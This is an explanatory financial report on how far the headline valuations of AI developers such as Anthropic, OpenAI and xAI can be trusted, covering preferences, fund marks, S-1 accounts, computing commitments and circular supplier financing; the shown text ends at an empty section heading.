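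This study uses "overvalued" in a narrow sense. The model assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price for their own shares and uses that price to estimate what all the other shares are worth. It therefore cannot detect a round in which everybody paid too much. If investors ignored their protections and paid what they thought a common share was worth, the headline valuation would correctly reflect their opinion, and the model would put the company's value too low.

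### Fast-growing companies

Many investors think the gap matters little, since the headline does not mislead buyers in the round, whose lawyers negotiated the terms. But employees who receive common shares or options may think their shares are worth the headline price. American tax rules allow for the difference, and companies normally have an appraiser value common shares separately when they grant options.

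Investors also argue that preferences hardly matter when a company is growing fast, because it will probably sell for far more than the preferred holders could claim. The worked example supports this. If the chance of the $0.5 billion sale is 10% instead of 50%, and investors still pay $100 a share, the good sale only needs to bring in about $10.6 billion. The company is then worth $9.55 billion, and the headline overstates its value by less than 5%.

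But growth protects older investors more than the newest ones. An investor who paid $30 for a share that now sells for $589 will almost certainly convert, while one who paid $589 needs the preference as soon as the company's value falls. The gap therefore depends on how likely the value is to fall from the latest price, which past growth is little help in predicting.

### The terms in the large AI rounds

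Anthropic's terms are simple by the standards of the unicorn study. Every round in Forge's table has a liquidation preference equal to the sum invested, without participation, and all rounds rank equally. The company pays the 6% dividend only if it declares one, and unpaid dividends don't accumulate. The table has no column for guaranteed returns at an IPO, so some rounds may include them.

Investors had put in about $118 billion by Forge's count, 12% of the headline valuation. Any sale above that sum would cover every preference in full, but the newest investors would still do better than others in a disappointing sale. If someone bought Anthropic for $500 billion, an equal split would give each share about $305. The May investors would instead take back their $589 a share, leaving about $287 for every other share. That is only 6% less than an equal split, because the May investors own so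 little of the company.

Such a sale is unlikely. It would be twice the size of SpaceX's purchase of xAI, and Anthropic was preparing a listing, in which investors would normally lose their preferences. The May buyers probably paid mostly for the common shares they expected to hold within a year. Preferences are therefore a much weaker reason to doubt Anthropic's headline valuation than they were to doubt Square's.

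A buyer of the whole company would also want control, and usually pays extra for it. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, outsiders get little control. Just before the listing, a company owned by the founders is to receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes in general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects most of the board. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries any right to profits. The headline valuation adds up the prices of small stakes, and nobody can gain control by buying more of them.

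OpenAI's investors have also protected themselves by holding back money until the company meets certain conditions. According to press reports at the time, SoftBank could have halved the $40 billion round of March 2025 if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of that year. Most of Amazon's $50 billion in the March 2026 round also depends on later events. An investor who can withhold money if things go wrong may accept a higher price than one who pays everything at once, which would raise the headline valuation just as a strong liquidation preference does.

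### Fund marks

Mutual funds that own private shares have to estimate what those shares are worth even when they aren't trading, because investors buy and sell units of the fund every day at a price based on its assets. The fund's own estimate is called a fund mark. If the mark is too low, new investors pay too little at the expense of existing ones, and if it is too high, investors who leave receive too much.

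*Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) compares the values that fund companies reported to the SEC and finds that they often differed considerably for the same security. The study tested whether the differences came from the cost of getting information, fear of lawsuits, or managers trying to flatter their results. Funds with larger private holdings or better access to information changed their valuations more often when there was no public news, and those valuations moved less in step with other funds'. Their returns also jumped less when the company raised a new round. These findings support the information-cost explanation.

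The 2019 draft of *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* found that funds updated their valuation of a private company every two and a half quarters on average, then revised it sharply when the company raised money. This made fund returns predictable, but there was little evidence that investors bought funds just before a new round to profit from it. When a round fell near the end of the year, funds near the top of the performance rankings raised their valuations more than other funds did. Managers have good reason to care about annual rankings, so access to information probably doesn't fully explain these larger increases.

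Late updates matter more when prices rise as fast as Anthropic's did. Its share price rose 151% between the rounds of March and September 2025, then another 84% by February 2026 and another 127% by May. A fund that had 1% of its assets in Anthropic in February and updated its mark only at the next round would have gained almost 1.3% all at once in May. Anyone who bought the fund the day before would have shared in a gain that had built up over three months.

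Fidelity raised its valuation of Anthropic before any new round, and by early November 2026 its latest disclosed mark was roughly $1.35 trillion, Welch reported, 40% above the headline valuation in May. This fits the finding that funds with large holdings update their marks between rounds. Fidelity had grounds for a higher price, since Anthropic's stated run-rate revenue rose by about 72% between May and the end of October, more than the mark did.

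Fidelity also knew that a listing was close. Its mark was about 10% below the $1.5 trillion Welch gave as Anthropic's target, though Welch had reported a target of $2 trillion less than three weeks earlier. A mark that moves towards an expected listing price is partly a forecast of what other investors will pay. Shannon (2026), in *Why Seeking Anthropic Exposure Via a Fund or ETF Probably Isn’t Worth It*, argued that people who bought such a fund to own some Anthropic had little to gain, because the holdings were small and the marks were high.

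A Fidelity fund valued X, the social network formerly called Twitter, far below the price set in a later deal. In August 2024 the fund valued its X shares at about a fifth of their 2022 cost, according to press reports, which implied that the company was worth less than $10 billion. In March 2025 xAI bought X with its own shares in a deal that valued X's equity at $33 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the higher figure does not prove that Fidelity was wrong.

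Fund companies' valuations of AI developers are harder to compare than they should be, partly because T. Rowe Price doesn't share its funds' private holdings with Morningstar. Fidelity's $1.35 trillion is one firm's estimate, and other holders may have disagreed.

Marks can also be wrong because funds treat unequal shares as equal. *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023) applied a model similar to Gornall and Strebulaev's to funds' older, lower-ranking shares. The funds reported these shares at 43% more than the model's value. That was close to the price of the newest shares, which were worth 48% more than the older ones. Some funds owned both kinds in the same company and gave them the same price, which implied two company values 37% apart.

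The overstatement was smaller when the fund company had long experience with private investments, when the latest round was at a lower price, and when an IPO was near. An IPO turns every share into an equal common share, so a mark that ignores differences between share classes becomes more accurate as the IPO approaches. The findings of Agarwal and colleagues therefore give less reason to doubt Fidelity's late-2026 mark on Anthropic than a fund's mark on a company with strict seniority and no IPO expected soon.

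### Sales by staff and early holders

Private resales provide prices between rounds. OpenAI's headline valuation was $300 billion in March 2025, and its staff sold shares that autumn at a price that implied $500 billion. Without that sale, databases would have shown no change until the next round, in March 2026. Resales can also reveal falls in value that headline valuations don't show, such as the 59% average discount on companies that last raised money in 2021.

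Resales often involve common shares or older preferred shares. If buyers pay the same for these as for the newest shares, they must either think the difference in preferences is worth very little or not have considered it. Court filings show that in March 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt exchange FTX agreed to sell most of its Anthropic shares at $30 each, the same price that Forge lists for new shares Anthropic sold that month. FTX's shares ranked equally with the new ones but had a smaller preference, because FTX had paid less for them, yet the buyers did not demand a discount.

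FTX had to sell, and a seller under pressure normally gets a lower price, so the match with the new round's price is a good sign that investors thought the shares were worth $30. Sales by staff are harder to interpret. Employees know more about the company than buyers do, so buyers may offer less for fear that bad news is behind the sale. But most employees have a simpler reason to sell, since nearly all their wealth is in one company. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* mentions that some of Anthropic's staff sold shares to investors before the listing, but this alone is not evidence that they thought the price was too high.

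In a company-run tender offer, the company usually sets the price, chooses the buyers and limits how much each person can sell, so the price is more like one negotiated in a funding round than a market price. It is still useful evidence because buyers pay it with their own money, but it doesn't show what the price would be if every holder could sell at once.

Unauthorised resales are weaker evidence of a company's value. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described competition for resold Anthropic shares as "rabid" and reported that demand for the May round had raised concerns about misconduct in private markets. According to Forge, Anthropic has warned that any sale or transfer without its approval would be void. Buyers in such sales may end up without shares, and sellers may not have any to sell. When few approved shares are available, prices in the remaining trades also reflect only the most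 eager buyers.

Fees also distort valuations. Many people and some funds buy through special-purpose vehicles. Cape Fear Advisors found that one closed-end fund has about 18% of its assets, or $134 million, in Anthropic through such a vehicle. If a buyer pays a 10% fee on top of a $600 share price, the buyer spends $660 and the seller receives $600. Multiplying each amount by Anthropic's total number of shares gives a valuation of about $980 billion based on what the seller receives and about $1.08 trillion based on what the buyer spends.

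## Company accounts of revenue, losses and computing commitments

A company's accounts are the best evidence of what it earns and owes, but a private company can keep them secret. Until October 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's finances mainly from its own announcements and leaked documents. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, with accounts up to the end of June. Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than a run-rate in a press release. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

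### Anthropic's sales and operating costs

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of the first half of 2025. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) compares them with those of earlier quarters. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
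|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | –13% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion | 19% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | 15% |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before financing costs and tax. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and non-cash donations.

Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08. This improvement is the main reason Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter, its only one in the seven quarters the prospectus covers.

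Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, which has little to do with how the business performs, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of sales. The company's adjusted margin of 15% is a less strict measure because it leaves out pay in shares, which uses no cash but reduces other shareholders' stake in the company.

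Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz attributed this partly to a rough patch in which rival models did better, and expected growth to pick up again. The company's later figures give some support for that forecast. Third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year, and the run-rate at the end of October was about $81 billion.

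### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, but the company reported one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history. Most of the loss came from its convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares.

An investor might lend a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 20 million shares, at $50 a share. If new investors later pay $100 a share, those 20 million shares are worth $2 billion, and so is the note. The company lists the note among its debts at its current value, so its debts rise by $1 billion. It records the increase as an expense, although no money has left the company. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the company has 20 million more shares.

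Anthropic's share price rose from about $259 in February to $589 in May. The rise added about $54 billion to the value of the 163 million low-priced shares that probably came from its notes, an amount equal to three quarters of the charge for the half-year.

| January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Rise in the value of notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion |
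| Other items outside operations | about $7.7 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion |

Such charges also made up $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put the nine-month net loss at $104 billion, of which $94 billion was this adjustment.

The loss corresponds to a gain for the noteholders. Amazon, the largest known holder, recorded about $50.5 billion of upward adjustments to its investments in the second quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's other shareholders bear a real cost, since the company issued shares for far less than they would sell for today. But it agreed to those terms when it sold the notes. The charge only records how much the notes turned out to be worth, and would have been a gain if the share price had collapsed.

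Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7 billion but still took in $3.9 billion in cash. About $2.3 billion of its expenses were non-cash share-based pay and donations. The rest of the difference, also about $2.3 billion, would come from items such as interest and the timing of payments. A company that collects from customers before it pays its suppliers can take in more cash than it earns, but the effect shrinks when growth slows. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion in total and still held $131 billion.

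### Anthropic's computing commitments

The accounts cover past results, but most of Anthropic's computing costs lie ahead. Mills noted that the company's second-quarter profit largely came before computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Estimates of the total vary because people count different things.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tully, from the first S-1 | $630 billion | seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
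| Mowshowitz, from the first S-1 | about $800 billion | computing commitments as a whole |
| Amendment of 2 November | $895.4 billion | all purchase agreements and leases, including recent ones |
| Amendment of 10 November | $900.9 billion | the same, updated |

Tully found that 70% of his total, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The larger total of $895.4 billion also includes about $213.8 billion in contracts that Anthropic can end or that start only if certain conditions are met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that set no fixed sum.

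Under a contract with SpaceX, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use computing clusters that xAI built, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, which took the terms from SpaceX's S-1. The payments could total $45 billion over the full term, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

Suppliers' filings are only a partial check on Anthropic's figures. Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in the filings of the data-centre company TeraWulf, but it found a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, only in a press release.

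A non-cancellable computing contract is a fixed cost, but the sales needed to cover it are uncertain. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion a year on such contracts and $60 billion on everything else. It earns $40 billion if sales are $200 billion, but loses $10 billion if they are a quarter lower, at $150 billion. If it could cut its computing in line with sales, it would spend $75 billion on computing and still earn $15 billion.

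A company with too much computing capacity could try to rent it to others. This would work if just one developer had lost customers. If demand for AI fell everywhere, every developer would have spare capacity, and the rent would be low.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). These figures imply an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and December 2030. To keep taking in $2.08 for each dollar of computing, Anthropic would then need sales of about $244 billion a year, or 3.6 times its third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in ten months at the third quarter's growth rate. If growth slowed to 50% a year, it would take a little over three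 years, with thinner margins or losses for much of that time.

Anthropic also risks losing customers to competitors if it buys too little computing capacity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. Buying too much could leave it unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects sales to be higher nine times out of ten. The $5.0 billion bill for short-term computing shows the cost of having too little capacity. But the percentile comes from the company's own forecasts, and nobody has long experience of forecasting sales that grow tenfold in a year.

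At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it owes under these contracts over the following twelve months. It could survive a bad year, but several in a row would be much harder.

Until now Anthropic has mostly rented computing power from companies that bought the chips. It now plans to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that others run. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. A buyer pays for chips upfront but records the expense over the years it uses them, so Anthropic's cash flow, which has so far looked better than its profit, could start to look worse.

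### Reported figures for OpenAI

What is known about OpenAI's finances comes from investor presentations, leaks and its partners' accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing the news site The Information, puts OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at about $5.7 billion and its operating margin at about –122%, which implies an operating loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic lost $1.7 billion in the same quarter on slightly lower revenue.

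OpenAI told investors that its revenue run-rate had grown by 77% in the third quarter, to about $50 billion net, so it must have been about $28 billion at the end of June. These figures fit the $35 billion in sales that OpenAI expected for the whole year.

OpenAI used up $8.5 billion of cash in 2025, according to the Financial Times as cited by Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*. Its internal projections show a further outflow of about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. That is more than twice the $122 billion funding round of March 2026, so the company's plan depends on raising much more money from private investors, lenders or the stock market.

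Leaked figures for Anthropic's revenue have been close to the actual ones, but a leaked figure for its margin was less accurate. Augment, citing press reports, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, and the accounts show $4.7 billion. Before the November amendment, Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, while the actual figures were $17.0 billion and 15%. Leaked revenue figures for OpenAI are therefore probably more reliable than leaked profit figures, provided it is clear what they count.

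OpenAI's net losses are as hard to interpret as Anthropic's. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's net loss for the first half of that year at $13.5 billion on sales of $4.3 billion, but more than half of the loss came from revaluing investors' rights to convert their stakes into shares.

OpenAI's computing commitments are more than $665 billion, according to press reports. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Both figures can be right if the larger one includes plans that OpenAI can still drop. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft is well documented. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted commercial sales that it had not yet delivered, and about 45% of that, or $281 billion, came from OpenAI. For most of the rest, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI must pay even if its sales disappoint. Anthropic's amendments show,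 at least roughly, how much Anthropic would have to pay in that case.

### The October 2026 revenue scare

On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. Earlier press reports had put the figure at $68 billion to $70 billion. Shares in companies that supply AI developers fell the same day, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave lost 8%, Oracle 5.5%, Intel 5.3% and Nvidia 2.9%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August.

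The market had already opened lower that morning, so the report did not cause the whole fall. Technology futures, which are bets on future share prices, recovered the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI's $20bn?* (2026).

The higher figure was gross, including the partners' share of sales, and the lower one was net, so the gap did not mean that OpenAI had lost customers or money. The difference still matters to investors in Oracle or CoreWeave, who want to know whether OpenAI can pay its computing bills. Anyone who had assumed that OpenAI was receiving $70 billion a year had good reason to reconsider.

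The $20 billion gap suggests that OpenAI's partners do much more than resell. If they kept 20% of each sale, they would need $100 billion of sales to produce that gap, more than OpenAI's total gross revenue of $70 billion. If they sold $30 billion of the $70 billion, they would be keeping two thirds of it. A share that large would make sense if a partner such as Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own computers and pays OpenAI something like a royalty.

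In that case the partner also pays for the computing. Adding the gross revenue to OpenAI's sales without adding the partner's computing costs would make OpenAI look more efficient than it is. Investors comparing it with Anthropic need to know who pays for the computing behind each sale as well as who books the revenue.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If those companies keep 20% of these sales, Anthropic's net revenue in the third quarter would be about $15.3 billion instead of $17.0 billion. The operating loss would be $567 million either way, because excluding their cut would reduce revenue and expenses by the same amount.

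### xAI's figures within SpaceX

The last separate figures for xAI come from internal documents that Bloomberg described in January 2026. xAI lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. That revenue is too small to include advertising on X, which xAI had bought. The company used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025.

SpaceX's S-1 of May 2026 added the contract to rent xAI's computers to Anthropic, a competitor, which could bring in $15 billion a year. The monthly payment of $1.25 billion is about 35 times what xAI's own products earned per month in late 2025. The rent would cover xAI's cash spending at its 2025 pace, but Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice. SpaceX can also give notice if it wants the capacity for its own models.

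### Builder.ai's restated sales

Builder.ai shows how wrong a private company's sales figures can be. The London company sold a service that was supposed to let people who couldn't program order an app easily, with AI doing much of the work. It raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority, which led a $250 million round in 2023, and its valuation passed $1 billion.

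In early 2025 Builder.ai's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, stepped down as chief executive, and the company re-examined its sales. According to press reports, it cut its sales figure for 2024 from $220 million to about $55 million and for 2023 from $180 million to about $45 million. A lender then seized $37 million from its accounts, leaving about $5 million, and in May 2025 the company announced that it would file for insolvency. It owed Amazon about $85 million and Microsoft about $30 million for cloud services.

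Bloomberg later reported that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian media company, had billed each other for similar sums over several years. If two companies do this without providing real services, both report higher sales but neither gains money. VerSe denied the allegation.

Experienced investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company whose real sales were about a quarter of what it had claimed. A revenue multiple based on the claimed sales would have been about a quarter of the true multiple, making the company look much cheaper than it was. The case is a reason to distrust unaudited figures from private companies, especially smaller ones that few outsiders examine.

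The evidence of fake or circular sales is weaker for Anthropic, because such sales don't leave a company with more cash and Anthropic collected $3.9 billion from its operations in six months. It has also published accounts under laws that punish false statements. OpenAI has not yet done so, and its figures still reach the public through presentations and leaks.

### Whether customers will stay, and at what price

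Even accurate accounts can't show whether a company's current customers will buy next year. Customers who pay by use, and can stop at any time, brought in $26.3 billion (79%) of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each spent $100,000 or more in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. But the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the third quarter's pace, that share would be roughly $17 billion a year. If one of these customers developed its own model or moved to a competitor, Anthropic's sales would fall almost immediately.

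Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers was spending nine times as much as the same group had spent a year earlier. Many of those customers could still have left. If ten customers each spent $1 million last year, eight have since left and the other two now spend $45 million each, retention is still 900%. The figure also comes from a year in which companies were trying out AI on a large scale, and some of the spending may have gone to experiments that they will end.

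Growth in the third quarter is limited evidence of how readily customers switch suppliers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% and OpenAI's run-rate by 77%, at a time when Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's models had become more competitive. Anthropic's figure compares whole quarters, while OpenAI's compares the start and end of a single quarter. Both companies were growing very fast, so customers may have been adding a second supplier rather than leaving the first. Businesses that buy Claude through a cloud marketplace can often find competing models there, which makes switching easier.

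Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Based on nine months' sales, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, which stricter enforcement would put at risk.

Prices are equally uncertain. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts cut about $600 million from Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, though revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Falling prices do little harm as long as usage grows faster and each task takes less computing. They would do much more harm if contracts fixed the computing bill, because a developer that halves its prices must sell twice as much to pay the same bill. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), that it "cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Such warnings are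 routine, but Anthropic has also agreed to make payments until 2045, which few companies have done.

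## Deals in which suppliers fund their own customers

Some of the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing also own shares in these two developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres, Nvidia makes most of the chips inside them, and each of the four has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Nvidia's rival AMD has offered OpenAI shares in AMD. In supplier financing, a seller invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys from the seller. Critics call these AI deals circular because part of the money returns to the company that paid it.

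### A worked example

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker records sales of $10 billion and a profit of $7 billion. Its cash falls by $3 billion, because it gets the $10 billion back but has paid to make the chips. It also owns the shares it bought for $10 billion, and its final gain depends on what they are eventually worth.

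| Final value of the shares | Chip maker's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7 billion gain |
| $5 billion | $2 billion gain |
| $3 billion | nothing |
| $0 | $3 billion loss |

A chip maker with such high margins can break even on shares that lose 70% of their value, so it may fund customers that no bank would lend to. But its loss is limited to $3 billion only if it had no other buyer for the chips. If someone else would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the chip maker gave up $10 billion for the shares. This applies to Nvidia, which has been short of supply. Nvidia (2026) reports that production costs were 25% of sales in the quarter to July 2026.

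In actual deals, customers usually promise to buy far more than the supplier invests. If a chip maker invested $10 billion in an AI company that had to buy $30 billion of chips, the other $20 billion would have to come from elsewhere. Some might come from the AI company's customers and some from its other investors, who will eventually want a return.

### What suppliers promised and what they paid

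Most of the sums below come from the companies' own announcements and filings. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) gives the terms of Amazon's latest deal with Anthropic, and AllMind lists Microsoft's and Nvidia's promises to Anthropic. Google's total is the sum of its investments up to 2025, as reported in the press, and the $10 billion that the economist Baker gives for 2026 in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia* (2026).

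| Supplier and customer | Investment announced | Paid | Purchases agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, OpenAI | $13 billion by 2025 | $11.6 billion by September 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion | not announced | at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (a 2025 plan) |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $50 billion | $15 billion at first, the rest on conditions | $138 billion of cloud services |
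| Amazon, Anthropic | up to $33 billion | $13 billion | over $100 billion in ten years |
| Google, Anthropic | over $13 billion, with more promised | over $13 billion | 5 gigawatts of capacity, price not published |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | up to $5 billion | part | $30 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia, Anthropic | up to $10 billion | part | up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
| AMD, OpenAI | rights to 160 million AMD shares | in stages | 6 gigawatts of AMD chips |

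In the four deals with a dollar figure for purchases, the customer agreed to buy about three to 19 times as much as the supplier promised to invest, so the suppliers' money cannot pay for these contracts by itself. Cape Fear Advisors found in an OpenAI income statement that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs, about $16 billion, went to Microsoft. That is more than Microsoft had promised to invest by 2025.

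Announced sums can shrink considerably before anyone signs a contract. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a plan that critics attacked at once (Smith 2025, *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*). Nvidia's part of OpenAI's March 2026 round was $30 billion. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis 2026), a running list of such deals, notes that the press reported a $600 billion financing plan between the two companies in July 2026, but that in August they signed a guarantee of up to $105 billion.

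Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much it has actually paid. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. In the first three of those months it added only $17.9 billion to its stakes in private companies, so it had probably not yet paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by late April. By August it had put roughly $50 billion into leading AI developers, according to The Next Web.

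AMD's deal works differently because OpenAI, the customer, can acquire shares in its supplier. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, close to a tenth of the company. OpenAI gains these rights in stages as it takes delivery of chips and as AMD's share price passes certain levels, up to $600. At that price all the shares would be worth $96 billion. The warrants resemble a discount on the chips, and under accounting rules AMD must subtract their value on the day it granted them from its sales.

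### Nvidia's guarantees

Nvidia also helps customers by guaranteeing their bills. SB Energy, a company owned by SoftBank, plans to build nine data centres in Ohio and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover part of the rent and power bills, up to $105 billion. In return, the site will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively. The guarantee takes effect building by building from 2028 and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. It ends early if OpenAI obtains a high enough credit rating.

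Nvidia's guarantees for all partners totaled $118 billion by late October 2026, up $9.5 billion in three months, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia has to pay only if a partner defaults.

Nvidia has also promised to rent computing power from smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. These agreements usually last six years and totaled $36 billion in July. A cloud company can take the capacity back whenever it finds a customer willing to pay more, and Nvidia's obligation then falls. Nvidia in effect insures the cloud company against having no customers.

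Some buyers also get more time to pay. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 in the previous quarter, and owed it $63 billion, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). He calculated that Nvidia's supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shareholdings total $581 billion. Almost half of that, $279 billion, does not support customers, because it is what Nvidia has agreed to spend on its own supplies, mainly memory and manufacturing.

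### The worry and the example of Lucent

Critics fear that sales and valuations are propping each other up. If investors value the chip maker in the worked example at 20 times its yearly profit, the $7 billion it earned from its own investment could add $140 billion to its market value. Yet that profit will not recur unless the chip maker invests again or the AI company finds other money. The AI company also benefits. Baker argues that Amazon's and Google's investments signaled confidence in Anthropic and made others more willing to fund it.

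If the next funding round values the AI company more highly, the supplier records a gain on its shares in that company. Gains on all of Nvidia's holdings made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit in the six months to July. But the International Monetary Fund, as quoted by Francis, warned in October 2026 of "wrong-way risk", in which a supplier's shares in a customer lose value just when the customer's orders are in danger.

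Telecom equipment makers funded their customers in a similar way around 2000. Lucent, once the manufacturing arm of the American phone company AT&T, lent money to new phone companies so that they could buy its networks. By late 2000 it had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. One customer, Winstar, could borrow up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in April 2001. Motorola had lent about $2 billion to the Turkish mobile operator Telsim, which stopped paying that year.

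A supplier that lends to its customers can lose much more from falling orders than from failed loans. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for customers' bad debts in its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years, but the drop in its yearly sales, by more than half over the same period, did far more damage. It lost $16.2 billion in 2001 alone.

Relative to sales, Nvidia's exposure is larger than Lucent's was. Its shareholdings of $99 billion, guarantees of $118 billion and rental promises of $36 billion total about 70% of its sales over the past four quarters. But some of the $99 billion, which Francis describes as stakes in Nvidia's customers, is in companies such as Intel that are not mainly buyers of its chips, and most of the guarantees have not yet taken effect.

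Nvidia can bear losses much better than Lucent could. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 2026 (Nvidia), while Lucent earned little more than $1 billion in all of its 2000 fiscal year. If all of Nvidia's shareholdings became worthless, the loss would equal about one and a half quarters of profit at the current rate. That rate would be very unlikely to continue, though, because some of the companies Nvidia owns shares in also buy its chips.

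### The suppliers' reply

In August 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief and now its interim chief executive, acknowledged that some people would call its support circular. She replied that Nvidia was "not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal separately. Jensen Huang, her predecessor as chief executive, argued in September that Nvidia puts in a little money and a lot comes back.

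When a supplier buys shares in a customer instead of lending to it, the customer has no interest to pay, but the supplier is paid last if the customer fails. Huang's argument is sound only if the money coming back to the supplier is mostly from people who use AI. If it comes from other investors, the supplier's sales still depend on those investors continuing to fund the customer.

Suppliers also have ordinary reasons to invest in their customers. *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a Bank for International Settlements study by Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), points out that a supplier can see how heavily customers use its products and how fast they are growing, while banks and other outside lenders often cannot. A customer may also want a close tie with a supplier whose products are scarce.

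Frost and colleagues measured how common such ties are by matching the investments of 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025 with records of who sold to whom. Other AI companies supplied 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies, and 46.4% of that money was in deals where an investor and the company also traded with each other, so about a quarter of all investment in AI companies was circular in this sense. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers counted an entire funding round as circular even if only one of its investors was a trading partner.

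### How much revenue comes from outside

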